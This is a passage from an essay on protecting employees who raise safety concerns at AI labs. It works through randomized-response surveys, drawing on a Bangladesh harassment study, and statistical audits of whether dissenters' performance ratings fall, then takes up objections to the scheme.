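*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this in the field. The study surveyed 2,245 workers at two Bangladeshi garment plants by phone about harassment by their supervisors. Interviewers asked some workers directly. For others, the survey automatically recorded two in every ten answers as complaints, whatever the worker said. These workers knew this in advance, and if a complaint leaked, the worker could say the survey had recorded it automatically.

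After subtracting the automatic complaints, the researchers found that reports of physical harassment had risen by 290%, from 1.5% of workers, and reports of sexual harassment by 271%, from 1.8%. Reports of threats, which were more common to begin with, rose by 45%. Neither leaving out the name of the worker's team and supervisor nor having a friendly conversation before the questions had a significant effect. The first result should worry a company that relies on promising anonymity, although the trial can't rule out a small benefit.

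A lab could use the same method to ask whether managers discourage safety concerns. Say 100 engineers work in a division, ten of them would answer yes, and the survey turns 20% of the other answers into yes. The result is 10 + (0.2 × 90) = 28 recorded complaints. The lab recovers the true share by subtracting the noise and rescaling:

(0.28 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.10, or 10%.

Yet if a manager sees one particular yes, the chance that the engineer meant it is only 10 in 28, or about 36%.

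The same noise makes it hard to judge a single manager. If the survey alters each answer independently, a manager with eight staff, none of whom complain, still has about a 50% chance of two or more recorded complaints. His pay should not depend on one such result. Several surveys together would give better evidence, and a suspicious result could lead to a mild response, such as coaching. The lab also should not wait for several people to complain before it acts. In the garment plants, according to Boudreau and colleagues, only 17% of the teams with at least one threatened worker had a second, and the figures for physical and sexual harassment were lower.

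Letting employees add the noise themselves is less reliable. In one older method, the respondent secretly rolls a die, says yes if it lands on one or two, and otherwise tells the truth. A frightened employee can ignore the die and say no. If everyone does that, a yes becomes incriminating again. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, by Chassang and Zehnder, found in laboratory experiments that automatic noise worked better than direct questions, though the older kind of method did better than theory predicted. Some participants also made false accusations. The Bangladesh analysis assumes there were none, which is more plausible for reports of sexual harassment in a conservative society than for engineers' reviews of a boss who has just given them a poor rating.

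Employees also have to trust whoever adds the noise, so an outside firm should run the survey and withhold the original answers from the lab. The noisy answers help identify which managers make it hard to give warnings like the one about deleted files. Noise is no use for the warning itself, because the lab needs to know exactly what is wrong.

### Auditing the ratings

After each cycle, an auditor outside the company's management should check whether dissenters' ratings fell more often than other people's. Suppose 15% of comparable staff drop at least one rating level in a normal year, and 60 people have raised formal concerns. If raising concerns makes no difference to ratings, about 60 × 0.15 = 9 of them should drop. If the auditor finds that 18 did, dissenters' ratings fell at twice the expected rate.

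That number would vary by chance, typically by one standard deviation, which here is √(60 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 2.77. A count of 18 is (18 − 9) ÷ 2.77 ≈ 3.25 standard deviations above the expected 9. By chance alone, an auditor would see 18 or more in about one of every 400 audits.

Most labs would have far fewer cases. With nine dissenters, the expected number of drops is 1.35, and three or more would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.14. Four or more would be unusual (about 0.03). But if objecting doubled the risk of a drop to 30%, four or more of the nine would drop only about 27% of the time, so the audit would miss the penalty nearly three times in four. A small lab would have to combine several years of cases before finding no penalty was good evidence that there wasn't one.

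A large gap could also have an innocent cause, because dissenters may differ from the people they are compared with. Suppose one-third of the comparison group held a top rating the year before, and 25% of them dropped, compared with 10% of everyone else, which gives the overall 15%. Suppose also that 40 of the 60 dissenters had held a top rating, perhaps because confident people object more. The expected number of drops among dissenters is then (40 × 0.25) + (20 × 0.10) = 12, and the gap shrinks from 3.25 standard deviations to just under 2.

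The bias could run the other way if dissenters are people whose work was improving, since an audit that counts only drops would miss anyone whose rating stayed flat but would have risen without the objection. The auditor should therefore match people on earlier ratings, level and type of work, and also look at promotions, stock grants and departures. If a gap remains, the auditor should read the individual files, since the statistics can't identify which of the 18 people received a lower rating because they objected.

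*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* proposes outside checks on whether labs follow their own safety rules, and the same reviewers could also audit performance ratings. The paper cites research in which employees told outside reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management. It also warns about cost and leaks, citing someone at Amazon Web Services who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to get into Capital One's data. To audit ratings, reviewers would need names and appraisals but no access to models, so the worst leak would hurt the dissenters more than the lab.

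### Objections to protecting dissenters

An engineer who expects a poor rating could file a concern in November just to get the credit. The company doesn't need to work out her motives. If she spends a weekend proving that a product deletes customers' files, the company has learned something useful even if she only wanted her bonus. The danger is that people will write many careful memos about trivial faults. The two judges can refuse credit for those, and a limit of one credit per cycle would remove the reason to file so many. The judges should not penalise weak concerns unless someone has knowingly made something up, because people who fear a penalty will keep their uncertain warnings to themselves.

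The complaint that these safeguards protect people who are bad at their jobs is harder to answer. In principle they don't, because the panel asks whether the company would treat someone who had never objected in the same way, and a record of missed deadlines from before March would help to answer that. But a busy manager may decide that giving a dissenter a low rating isn't worth the trouble. If the dissenter does poor work and gets away with it, her colleagues will notice and may come to see objecting as a way to avoid criticism. A fast panel and a willingness to approve well-documented low ratings would limit this, but probably not eliminate it.

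Launches will also be slower if more people object. The company can still overrule every objection, and the NRC's trials suggest that a formal objection need not take months. But even a few days matter to a lab whose competitor may release something similar next week. How much the delay matters depends on how often the extra warnings are right, which nobody knows for any lab.

The design is weakest on confidentiality, because most of its safeguards require someone to know who objected. Confidentiality is also harder to protect when few people object, as the NRC found with its survey of objectors. At a lab, the safety office, the outside rater, the panel and the auditor would all learn the engineer's name. The lab can give each of them only the records they need, and publish audit results only for large groups. If the engineer objected openly, she loses little when they learn her name. A colleague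 who reported the same fault privately has more to lose, so he should be able to decide whether the extra protection is worth having his name on the list.
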